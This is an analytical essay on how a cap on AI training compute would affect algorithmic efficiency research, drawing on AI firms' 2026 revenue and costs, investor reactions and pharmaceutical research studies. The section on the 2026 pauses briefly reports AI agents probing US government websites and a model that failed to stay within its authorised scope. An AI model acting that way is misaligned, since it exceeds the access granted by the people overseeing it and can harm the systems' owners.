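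The firm may also be short of cash. The model above assumes that a firm can fund any research that is worth more than it costs, so money saved on a cancelled run makes no difference to a. If cash is scarce, the firm will do research only if each dollar spent returns, say, $1.50. In the straight-line case it would then stop at a = 0.67 and spend $1.3 billion. If the cancelled run relieves the shortage, it continues to a = 1 and spends $3 billion, even though V isn't concave.

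### Adding a rival

AI firms also do research to avoid losing customers to each other. Suppose two firms split a market worth $60 billion a year, and a tenfold advantage in effective compute moves ten percentage points of the market, or $6 billion, to the firm that has it. Both train at the cap, so the only advantage either can have is in efficiency. Each firm does research until

M × s = r'(a)

where M is the size of the market and s is the share won per tenfold advantage. With the research costs used above, both choose a = 1 and spend $3 billion. Neither wins any customers from the other, and both would be $3 billion better off if they could agree to stop, but neither can trust the other to do so.

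Training compute doesn't appear in this equation, so if both firms face the same cap, the cap's level affects research only through market size. The shape of V also matters much less than it did for a single firm. If the cap shrank the market by 20%, to $48 billion, each firm would choose a = 0.8 and spend $1.9 billion. That is a substantial cut, but smaller than in the convex case without a rival, where spending fell to $1.1 billion.

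This explains why the incentive would survive a cap, but not why it would grow, since firms also compete on efficiency without a cap. It might grow because a cap removes differences in compute. A firm with a tenth of its rival's compute may lose most customers whatever it does, so a 20% gain in efficiency wins it very few. At equal compute, the same gain might put it in first place. Byrnes's point about benchmark scores is a version of this argument, and it corresponds to a higher s in the equation.

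Copying weakens the rivalry argument. Competitors can copy a training technique, though not a cluster of chips. They can learn it from a published paper or a departing employee, or work it out once they know it is possible. If rivals match every advance within six months, an advance that would otherwise have earned money for two years earns about a quarter as much. Price competition between equally good models also lowers M. So the rivalry argument is strongest for firms that can keep their methods secret and don't have to pass all the gains on to their customers.

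### Whether labs already do all they can

Stein-Perlman thought the idea of labs switching from compute to algorithms "sounds very false", and guessed that the two don't really trade off. In a footnote, he considered the explanations he could imagine for a cap speeding up algorithmic progress and found each implausible.

One was that staff could move from increasing training compute to improving algorithms. He called this "kind of plausible" but had a vague sense that AI research labour doesn't work that way. Someone who keeps thousands of chips running together may not be good at inventing training methods. That is a fair point about the first year of a cap, but over five years a firm can hire different people. Labs also now spend far more on AI coding systems, which can switch tasks immediately. Researchers may not need large training runs for much of this work either. *Compute Requirements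 for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates what share of a catalogue of past innovations researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Another explanation was that the lab's money could move in the same way. Stein-Perlman answered that labs aren't short of money for algorithmic research. If he is right, the cash left over from a cancelled run wouldn't change how much they spend on it, as in the one-firm model without a cash shortage. But Calero described AI firms as short of chips, and cancelling a giant run would free many chips for experiments, unless the treaty also limited research compute. It is less certain how useful the chips would be, because a hundred small improvements found separately may not work together in one model.

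The last explanation was that the lab had been making much less algorithmic progress than it could have. Stein-Perlman asked why it hadn't been making more. This is the hardest of his objections to answer, because efficiency is worth a lot to a lab even without a cap. In the thread under Byrnes's post, a reader similarly guessed that plenty of effort was already quietly going into algorithms, and that a pause on scaling wouldn't raise it by much. Byrnes didn't think that more effort would bring quick results. His example in the same thread was belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities, which Judea Pearl published in 1982, although Byrnes thought that the computers of the 1960s could have run it.

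The best reply came from the reader who had raised the issue of harder gains. Labs do try to improve their algorithms while compute is growing, the reader wrote, but researchers who expect twice as much compute next time will find different improvements from researchers who expect no more. Suppose one technique triples efficiency at 10^27 FLOP but adds only 20% at 10^24, while another doubles efficiency at 10^24 and does nothing at 10^27. A lab planning a 10^27 run will fund the first and ignore the second. Under a cap of 10^24, it will do the opposite. The lab wasn't making a mistake by ignoring the second technique before the cap, because that technique would not have helped the run it was planning.

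Cunningham and colleagues support this reply in an appendix. They argue that algorithmic progress so far has favoured large scales. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to use them, so even a great leap in algorithms, perhaps from automated research, would not help a developer held at the cap. But they add that a long-term compute constraint might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. They call this a kind of "directed technical change", the name of Acemoglu's theory. They present it only as a possibility and don't estimate how much progress it would bring. Their argument also complicates the one-firm model, in which an efficiency gain has the same effect at every scale.

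The reader also suspected that current methods were very inefficient, so that a serious search under fixed compute might find techniques that also scale better. Stein-Perlman said he would be surprised if such a search were the better way to find techniques that scale but labs weren't already trying it. The reader's examples were RWKV, a design that takes less compute to run than the transformer, and low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer digits. RWKV is a weak example because, as the reader admitted, it saves compute in running a model, not in training it. Low-precision arithmetic is a better example. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* lists mixed-precision training among the improvements behind DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model whose makers had limited access to advanced chips, although it also notes that the model's most important innovations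 work best at scale.

Stein-Perlman's question is therefore a good objection to the claim that labs have overlooked large gains of the kind they already want, but a much weaker objection to the claim that a cap changes which gains they want. He said that he was quite unsure, and that contrary opinions from people at major labs would change his mind.

If researchers turn to techniques for small runs, their early progress could be fast, because few well-funded labs have worked on the problem. Those techniques would do little for the giant runs that might follow if the cap ended, so the overhang would be smaller. But they would work well on a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, the kind of site inspectors have the most trouble finding. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* raised another concern, that a pause on large models would redirect the field toward kinds of AI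 that are harder to align with human intentions.

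## How far AI revenue depends on training larger models

The funding argument holds only if investors were counting on larger models to earn money that smaller ones won't. Anthropic's October prospectus and leaks about OpenAI allow a rough test of this.

### What the two firms earn

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to an updated version of the filing reported in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Subtracting the $16.3 billion from the first half leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter. OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story that relies on one unnamed person. The operating losses in the table come from *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026).

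| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Growth since a year earlier | about 13× | nearly 3× |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Origin of the figures | Company disclosures | Leaks from an investor call |

According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press, Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This raises Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, but probably not by enough to change which firm's is larger. Partner fees and marketing together cost Anthropic about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute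 goes to R&D* (2026). Taking the same share off its third-quarter revenue would still leave $13.7 billion.

Journalists more often quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year and is a much worse guide. Mills (2026) relied on unnamed sources for the figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, published in late September. OpenAI's finance chief later said that the company had ended that month with annualised revenue close to $50 billion, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Each firm also has its own formula. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve months of subscriptions. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026), who wrote *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s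 disappointing debut*.

### How revenue moves with capability

AI Futures Project estimates that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining models' results on many benchmarks. If that held, a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach $100 billion after one such gain and $1 trillion after another, so the second gain would add ten times as much revenue as the first.

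To compare this with the one-firm model above, suppose that 15 points take a hundredfold increase in effective compute. (The true number is uncertain, but any constant number gives the same shape.) Revenue then rises about 3.2 times for each tenfold increase in effective compute, an elasticity of 0.5. A rise of only 26% per tenfold increase was enough to make value convex, so value is strongly convex here, and the one-firm model predicts that a cap would reduce efficiency research.

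The figure can't support so strong a conclusion, partly because capability and time have risen together. If the best score goes up by a similar amount every year, a chart of revenue against capability looks just like a chart of revenue against the date, so it can't be used to separate the effect of capability from that of other causes that grow with time, such as adoption. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Some of them came because Claude had improved, but others had presumably just finished a trial or hired someone who knew how to use it.

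A second problem is that the two firms' revenue has grown at very different speeds, although both sell models near the frontier. Anthropic's grew about thirteenfold in a year and OpenAI's not quite threefold. Their combined revenue, which leaves out the effect of customers switching from one to the other, grew between five and six times. A curve fitted to Anthropic alone would have shown more than twice that growth.

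Customers also respond to how good a model is compared with its rivals. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026. GPT-6.2 then disappointed many users, and at the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the new model for much of the shortfall. But Google's Neon model was taking market share in the same weeks, and a tester quoted by Forlini recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding instead. Anthropic had a slow quarter just before, which Mowshowitz attributed to a period when its models compared less well with rivals.

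A cap on all firms would hold back each firm's rivals too. Suppose two firms earn $50 billion each, and one releases a better model that wins $10 billion from the other and $2 billion from new customers. Its revenue rises by 24%, while the industry's rises by 2%. An investor who looked only at the winner would overestimate twelvefold the percentage growth the industry loses when no firm can release such a model.

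*Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, quotes the prospectus as reporting that models Anthropic released in the six months to September 30 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. This suggests that a firm would lose most of its sales within a year if it alone stopped releasing models, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole industry stopped. Customers move to the newest Claude because it exists, and often because it is cheaper for the same task. If no company released a newer model, most customers would presumably keep using the one they had. A new release also needn't come from a larger training run.

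Past growth doesn't settle whether revenue will level off either. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%, and OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, but such short slowdowns are weak evidence of a ceiling. However, the two firms' combined revenue is already running at about $108 billion a year, and two more tenfold increases would bring it to nearly a tenth of the world's economic output. That could happen if AI comes to do a large part of the world's work, but otherwise growth has to slow before then. The data so far fit convex value better than concave value, though they don't show how much of the growth came from more capable models and how much from wider adoption.

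### What firms could still sell under a cap

Running existing models, which most of the proposed caps allow, is now profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing as well, it kept 66 cents.

The company could probably have sold more, since its filing says "customer demand exceeds available compute". Its sales have therefore been limited by chips as well as models. A cap on training runs would free some chips for customers, so revenue might rise at first. Each dollar of serving cost brought in about $6.80, and at that average rate moving $1 billion of computing from research to customers would bring in $6.8 billion. This is an upper bound, because the customers still waiting are likely to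 pay less than those already served.

New products would add some revenue under a cap. Advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, has reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, and the company is preparing models for cybersecurity. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users. Serving costs also keep falling. Anthropic says that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, and that it has preserved its margins.

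A firm in this position could keep growing and still disappoint the people who financed it. The table is based on the assumption that, without a cap, the two firms' combined revenue would have repeated its growth of the past year, about 5.6 times. It then leaves out the part of that growth that came from better models, which nobody has measured.

| Share of growth that came from better models | Revenue after a year without better models | Shortfall against the forecast |
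|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 4.0× | 29% |
| Half | 2.4× | 58% |
| Four fifths | 1.4× | 75% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so "half" means that better models and everything else each multiplied revenue by 2.4. In every row, revenue grows but investors get less than they expected. The table overstates the shortfall, because 5.6-fold growth was unlikely to continue and models would keep improving under a cap as efficiency rose. Rising sales after a treaty still wouldn't refute the funding argument, which is about investors' expectations.

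### Falling prices and open-weight rivals

Revenue from existing models also depends on their price, and the price of a fixed level of capability falls quickly. OpenAI won back customers in 2026 partly through aggressive price cuts. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. If a firm cuts its price by 40%, customers have to use 67% more for revenue to stay level. They have done so until now, but new abilities have given them new uses for the models.

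Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. Amazon released its first, Ergo, in December 2026. Amazon also invests in Anthropic, rents it chips and resells Claude (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026), so it can profit whichever model a customer picks. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long contract and could leave at any time, and five customers make up about a quarter of its revenue (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026).

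Copying leading models helps rivals catch up faster. Anthropic disclosed that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from companies that broke its usage policies. OnlyCFO believes these were mainly competitors using Claude to train their own models. If that is right, Anthropic earned about $2 billion in nine months from sales that helped its rivals catch up.

A high cap would make all this worse, because leaders could no longer move ahead, but a low one could protect them for a while. Suppose a firm's best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a treaty lets the firm keep selling it but limits new runs to 10^24. A newcomer then needs a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency to match it. That takes a little over four years if efficiency improves 3 times a year, two years at 10 times, and about thirteen months at 60 times, the fastest catch-up estimate. Without a cap, or with a cap of 10^27,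 a newcomer with enough money could match the model at once.

The protection would be incomplete. Existing open-weight models would keep pushing down prices for any task they can do, and a newcomer that could train on the older model's answers would need less than a hundredfold efficiency gain. Still, the firms with the most to lose from a strict cap would own the only models that nobody could legally rebuild, and could charge for them.

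### Where the money goes

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 are the most detailed recent ones. OnlyCFO calculated that counting half of research and development as a cost of serving customers would lower Anthropic's gross margin from about 85% to 55.5%, which implies total research and development spending of about $9.7 billion. Combining this figure with Tom's Hardware's estimate of the compute used for research gives a rough breakdown of the company's costs.

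| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion | Share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, experiments and internal use | at least 5.9 | 35% |
| Research staff and other research costs | at most 3.8 | 22% |
| Serving paying customers | 2.4 | 14% |
| Sales and marketing, with cloud partners' fees | 3.2 | 19% |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 10% |
| Total | 17.0 | 100% |

The table leaves out the filing's headline net loss of $80.7 billion because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. The charge reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares, which became more valuable as the company's value grew.

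No public figures separate the cost of Anthropic's final training runs from that of its experiments. The best evidence is still an estimate that final runs used a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI was much smaller then. Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025. If the same tenth applied to Anthropic in 2026, final runs would have cost it about $0.6 billion in six months, or 3.5% of its operating costs. Cancelling them would save very little by itself, though a general decision to compete less could save more.

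OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. Its revenue and operating loss together imply costs of about $21 billion in the third quarter alone.

### A cap as the end of a spending race

In the two-firm model above, both firms would gain if they cut research together, but neither could trust the other to do it. A cap that binds every lab limits how much each one risks by cutting research.

Based on its accounts, Anthropic would have saved about $2.9 billion in the first half of 2026 by spending 30% less on research. It keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving, partner fees and marketing, so the cut would have left it worse off only if it lost more than $4.4 billion, or 27%, of its revenue. A firm that cut alone might well lose that much. If every firm cut at once, the losses would be smaller, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

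Some investors would welcome this. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager whom Moran quotes, thinks the market may be moving from "investment in compute at any cost" to valuing what the compute produces.

Higher profits wouldn't necessarily protect efficiency research, though. In the example, profit rises because research spending falls, so ending the race could raise a cash-rich firm's profits while shrinking its research budget. OpenAI, by contrast, expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and depends on investors for more cash, so relief from the race might let it keep research it would otherwise have to cut. The race also wouldn't end completely, because firms would still compete on efficiency.

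Contracts also limit the saving. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals with stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, is about $68 billion a year. The SpaceXAI contract used as an example earlier is among the easiest to leave, since Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The deals with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $430 billion, and Anthropic can't leave them unless the other side defaults or, in a few cases, fails to deliver. If a cap stopped the growth Anthropic expected when it signed them, it would have more chips than it could pay for, and a strong reason to rent them out or sell more inference, probably at falling prices.

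Investors are paying mostly for growth. If Anthropic never grew again and made 30 cents of profit on every dollar of revenue, it would earn about $20 billion a year. Investors who discount future profits at 15% a year would value those profits at $136 billion. Adding roughly $210 billion of cash, including the proceeds of its share sale, brings the total to about $350 billion, less than a quarter of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which it sold shares in November. The rest depends on future growth, though some of that growth could come from existing models reaching more customers. A cap could therefore raise the firm's profits over the next two years and still lower its value, and with it the amount investors would put in.

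It is less clear how quickly investors would withdraw. Epoch AI argues that they fund compute in steps, each perhaps ten times larger than the last, and look at the returns on one step before paying for the next. A cap would cancel the next step without showing that scaling is unprofitable, as disappointing returns would, so investors might still believe in AI and look for another way to invest in it. Efficiency research would be a natural choice if they thought a firm could keep the benefit to itself.

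### Investors and the pauses of 2026

Several labs held back training for safety reasons in 2026, which is the closest available test of how investors would react to a limit on training. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay in September urging the industry to slow down.

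Investors then bought Anthropic's shares eagerly. Anthropic priced them at $83 on November 18, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reported that orders were nearly seven times the supply, although the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had fallen 4.4% in a week. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei promised on the first day of trading that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary". The shares later dipped below their listing price, but by early December they were about 45% above it.

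OpenAI had a harder autumn. Reuters reported in late September that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. By November it was raising money at $1.25 trillion, and in December it was struggling to fill a smaller round of $20 billion. Investors had reasons for caution other than the pauses. They were worried about debt-funded spending across the industry, and OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. GPT-6.2 then got a weak reception. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12% in a day. Nvidia fell 8%, though its chief executive had also just faced a hostile Senate hearing. Two months of flat sales at one firm seem to have alarmed the market more than the pauses had.

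The pauses provide almost no evidence about hiring. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, but a headcount on one date can't show whether the company was hiring more slowly than before.

Even a reaction to these pauses alone would have been hard to see in share prices. In the earlier example, a cap lowers profit by 40% while it lasts and investors discount at 15%, so a two-week pause should lower a firm's value by about 0.2%. By comparison, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price on a single morning. The firms also kept selling during the pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, Terra in October and GPT-6.2 after that, so customers hardly noticed that training had stopped.

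A lab that pauses voluntarily while its rivals continue also risks losing customers to them, so a month's pause should cost it more than a month under a cap that stops every lab. Anthropic made the same distinction in its prospectus. It committed to admitting outside evaluators but, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to make AI that improves itself. People who bought the shares after reading that may have believed that a general slowdown would cost them little, or that one would never happen.

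## How research spending and staffing respond when expected returns fall

If a cap lowers what investors expect AI firms to earn, efficiency research slows only if the firms cut their research budgets and the smaller budgets pay for less work. Nobody has measured either response for AI. Economists have most closely studied how research responds to expected returns in medicines, where firms also pay for research long before they know what it will earn. A change in the population or the law can enlarge the market for one kind of drug without changing the others, which makes the effect on research easier to see.

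### What happens to new drugs when a market grows

Research and revenue rise together partly because firms do more research where they expect larger sales, and partly because successful research creates sales. To measure how sales affect research, economists need a change in the market that the research didn't cause.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population to study how market size affects the number of new drugs. They estimated how heavily people of each age used each of 33 categories of drug, held those patterns fixed, and calculated how each market would have changed between 1970 and 2000 as the number and incomes of people of each age changed. As the baby boomers grew older, the markets for drugs that young people use shrank, and those for drugs that middle-aged people use grew. When a potential market was 1% larger, US regulators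 approved about 4% more new non-generic drugs in that category, and 4–6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the country.

These responses look very large because they are measured against the potential market, which leaves out changes in how much people of a given age use a drug. A 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, so the elasticity with respect to actual sales is about 1 to 1.5.

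Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used worldwide sales from 1997 to 2007 and got a much lower figure, 0.23. Because new drugs can themselves enlarge a market, they predicted each market's size from the number of deaths from the relevant diseases and from countries' national incomes. Their estimate implies that it takes about $2.5 billion of additional revenue to bring one more new drug to market. They thought this plausible because manufacturing and distribution took nearly half of a drug's revenue, which would leave the firm about $1.25 billion, a little more than the $800 million to $1 billion it cost to develop a drug.

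Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013), in *Market Size and Innovation*, studied Medicare Part D, which subsidises prescription drugs for elderly and disabled Americans. Congress passed it in 2003, and the cover began in 2006. They compared 49 classes of drug from 1998 to 2010, including some that Medicare patients use heavily, such as Alzheimer's treatments, and some that they hardly use, such as contraceptives. In the classes that Medicare patients use most, the number of drugs entering Phase 1, the first trials in people, exceeded the earlier trend by 26% in 2004–2005, 33% in 2006–2007 and 51% in 2008–2010. The elasticity was 2.4 to 4.7 for these trials and 2.8 for new drug launches.

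The number of trials rose before the insurance started, so firms were responding to a forecast, and they did so within two years. A treaty that capped AI training would also change forecasts first.

*The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) converts the three results into elasticities with respect to US revenue. The last column shows the effect each elasticity implies if revenue halves, a much larger change than any in the studies.

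| Study | Source of the change in the market | Elasticity | Fall in new drugs if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing population | 1 to 1.5 | 50–65% |
| Dubois and colleagues | Deaths from disease, national income | 0.23 to 0.58 | 15–33% |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare Part D | 2.8 | 86% |

The upper figure for Dubois and colleagues assumes that sales outside the United States have no effect on research. The whole response would then have to come from the US share of revenue, which is about 40%, and 0.23 divided by 0.4 is 0.58.

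### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the gap comes from the length of time each study covers. When drug companies expect larger sales, they all start more projects, then start fewer once they realise that the new projects will compete with each other. Darren Filson, who led the review, modelled this process in 2012. If every country in the model abolishes price controls, the number of research programmes at first almost triples, then settles at about 50% above its old level. Blume-Kohout and Sood observed only the early years after the law passed, so their figure probably overstates the lasting effect.

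The size of the fall in expected revenue also matters. Suppose a firm has three projects that cost $1 billion each and are expected to bring in $1.2 billion, $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion. If revenue falls by 10%, all three are still worth doing. If it falls by 30%, the firm drops the weakest, and if it falls by half, it drops all three. Abbott and Vernon (2007) found this pattern in a simulation with realistic costs, which Filson and colleagues review. The elasticity was about 0.6 for price cuts of 10–25% and about 1.4 for cuts of 40–50%.

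The response also depends on how easily newcomers can enter. In Filson's model, when only a few firms have the specialised know-how, they earn unusually high profits, so a small fall in revenue leaves all their projects worth doing and the elasticity is zero. Frontier AI is somewhat like this, although a strict cap would lower the cost of entry.

All three studies compare classes of drug with each other, which makes their results harder to apply to AI. If a company moves chemists from antibiotics to heart drugs because the market for heart drugs has grown, the comparison counts the move as a response, even though total research hasn't changed. A cap would hit the whole frontier AI industry at once, so an estimate that includes movement within an industry probably overstates how much total research would fall. On the other hand, investors can easily take their money out of AI altogether.

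The drug studies also count finished drugs or trials, but the funding argument depends on how budgets respond. If doubling a research budget less than doubles the number of discoveries, budgets must respond more strongly than the number of drugs does. This raises the estimate by an unknown amount.

Filson and colleagues conclude that the long-run elasticity with respect to revenue typically lies between 0.25 and 1.5, so halving revenue would mean a fall of 16% to 65%. They also say that reasonable sceptics could question each of the studies.

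### When the United States began to bargain over drug prices

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate the prices of some of its best-selling drugs, which gave economists a case of falling expected revenue to study. Negotiated prices apply nine years after approval for small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, and thirteen years after approval for biologics, which are made in living cells.

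The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to prevent only about 1% of new drugs over thirty years. In its simulation model, an 18% fall in expected profit leads to 8% fewer new drugs a year by the third decade, an elasticity of about 0.45. Filson and colleagues consider this too low, partly because the model assumes that firms do as much discovery work as before, whereas in Filson's own model firms cut discovery most. FREOPP, an American think tank, predicted an even smaller loss in *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D*, estimating that the first round of negotiations, on ten drugs, would result in 0.62 fewer new drugs in total.

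The evidence since then is mixed. In *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research body funded by drug companies, counted trials of approved drugs. Industry-funded trials fell 36.6%, from 144 a month before the law to 92 after it. Government-funded trials also fell, by 28.3%, though the law gave governments no reason to cut them. Relative to government trials, industry trials fell by only about 11%. After allowing for earlier trends, however, NPC found a significant drop only in industry trials.

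NPC's method alone could also produce a decline. It counted only drugs approved by March 2026. A drug that entered trials in 2016 had ten years to win approval, while one that entered in 2025 had about one, so the count omits many recent trials of drugs that may yet succeed. The comparison within cancer drugs is more informative. Trials of small molecules, which the law affects sooner, fell by 3.4 a month more than trials of biologics. NPC also cites Kang and colleagues, who looked at all trials and found the total stable, but fewer trials at firms whose drugs were subject to negotiation.

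Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, used large drug companies' quarterly accounts from 2017 to 2024 to compare research spending at firms that earned more of their revenue from Medicare with spending at firms that earned less. The firms more dependent on Medicare raised their spending more, the opposite of the expected pattern if the law had hurt research, although the difference was statistically significant in only one version of the test. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that has long backed lower drug prices, funded the study, so both sides of this dispute have sponsors with a stake in it.

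Frank and Graham also noticed that the industry gave two different accounts of the law. Its trade association told a court that the law would drastically slow innovation, while AstraZeneca's finance chief told investors that the impact would be "manageable" and Sanofi's chief executive expected no meaningful effect. The trade association's warning could help get the law overturned, whereas executives who warn investors about lost revenue lower their own share price. AI firms' warnings about a cap would deserve similar skepticism.

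The law is a poor test of how companies respond to a large shock, though. The negotiated drugs bring in about 10% of their makers' revenue, according to an analysis reported in *IRA price reductions to have little impact on future innovation, analysis finds* (Myshko, 2026). If the prices of those drugs fell by 40%, the companies would lose 4% of their revenue, and the range from Filson and colleagues would imply 1% to 6% less research. A change that small is hard to find in company accounts. The law also caps what patients pay for drugs each year, which should increase sales.

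China's government covers drugs under public insurance in return for large price cuts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that this policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year, compared with vaccines, which it doesn't cover. Firms responded to total expected revenue, which can rise while prices fall. An AI firm that expected to sell its existing models to many more customers under a cap might likewise have little reason to cut research.

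### Whether pay or jobs would fall first

A smaller research budget doesn't have to mean less research, because the price of research can fall too. Most research money pays salaries, and the number of trained scientists can't grow quickly, so employers with more money bid against each other for the same people. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used a national wage survey and found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do much defence work. According to Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining and civil engineers, who do little defence work, got no such rise.

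Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of research spending may be 30–50% too high. If those estimates treat every extra dollar as extra research work, about a quarter to a third of the money went to higher wages.

If the effect works in reverse, a fall in spending would lower pay and leave some of the work in place. How much depends on the elasticity of labour supply, written η here, which is the percentage change in the number of researchers when pay changes by 1%. Spending on staff is pay multiplied by headcount. If it changes by a factor B, headcount changes by

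B^(η / (1 + η))

and pay by B^(1 / (1 + η)). The table shows the effect of halving the staff budget, so B is 0.5.

| Elasticity of labour supply (η) | Fall in headcount | Fall in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 37% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 37% | 21% |

Goolsbee's larger correction, in which a third of the money goes into wages, corresponds to the last row. The first row is more likely for leading AI researchers, because many earn far more than they could outside the field. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, with a staff of roughly 4,000.

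Suppose a researcher earns $2 million at a lab and could earn $500,000 as a software engineer elsewhere. Under an international cap, which would affect every lab, her pay could fall by 75% before she had a financial reason to leave. An engineer who earns $400,000 and could get $350,000 elsewhere would reach that point after a cut of 12.5%. If money were all that mattered, a lab under financial pressure would therefore lose engineers on ordinary salaries sooner than its star researchers.

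Employers in most industries avoid cutting salaries and dismiss people instead. At AI labs, pay may fall before jobs do, because so much of it is in shares that a fall in the firm's value lowers pay without anyone deciding to cut it. The firm can restore pay by granting more shares, which dilutes its other owners' stakes. It has to grant new recruits more shares or offer them less than it offered recruits the year before.

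Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, employees who sell theirs may need a salary less, which could also speed up departures. Someone with $10 million can leave as soon as the work stops being interesting, and a cap would make it less interesting for people who joined to build the largest models. Others might prefer the puzzle of getting more out of a small run. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many researchers leave or why, so it is not known which group is larger.

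Goolsbee's finding also applies to a smaller share of the budget in AI than in the research he studied. At Anthropic, computing took at least 60% of research spending in the first half of 2026, so lower staff pay can cushion no more than about 40% of its research budget. A general fall in demand could also lower chip rents, but Anthropic is already committed to long contracts.

### How fast telecommunications research shrank after 2001

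Telecommunications firms spent heavily on fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s because investors expected internet traffic and revenue to keep growing rapidly. When those forecasts collapsed, network operators stopped buying equipment. Lucent Technologies, which made much of that equipment and owned the famous industrial laboratory Bell Labs, reported roughly these figures.

| Financial year | Revenue | Research and development | Employees at year end |
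|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $21.3 billion | $3.5 billion | 77,000 |
| 2002 | $12.3 billion | $2.3 billion | 47,000 |
| 2003 | $8.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 34,500 |

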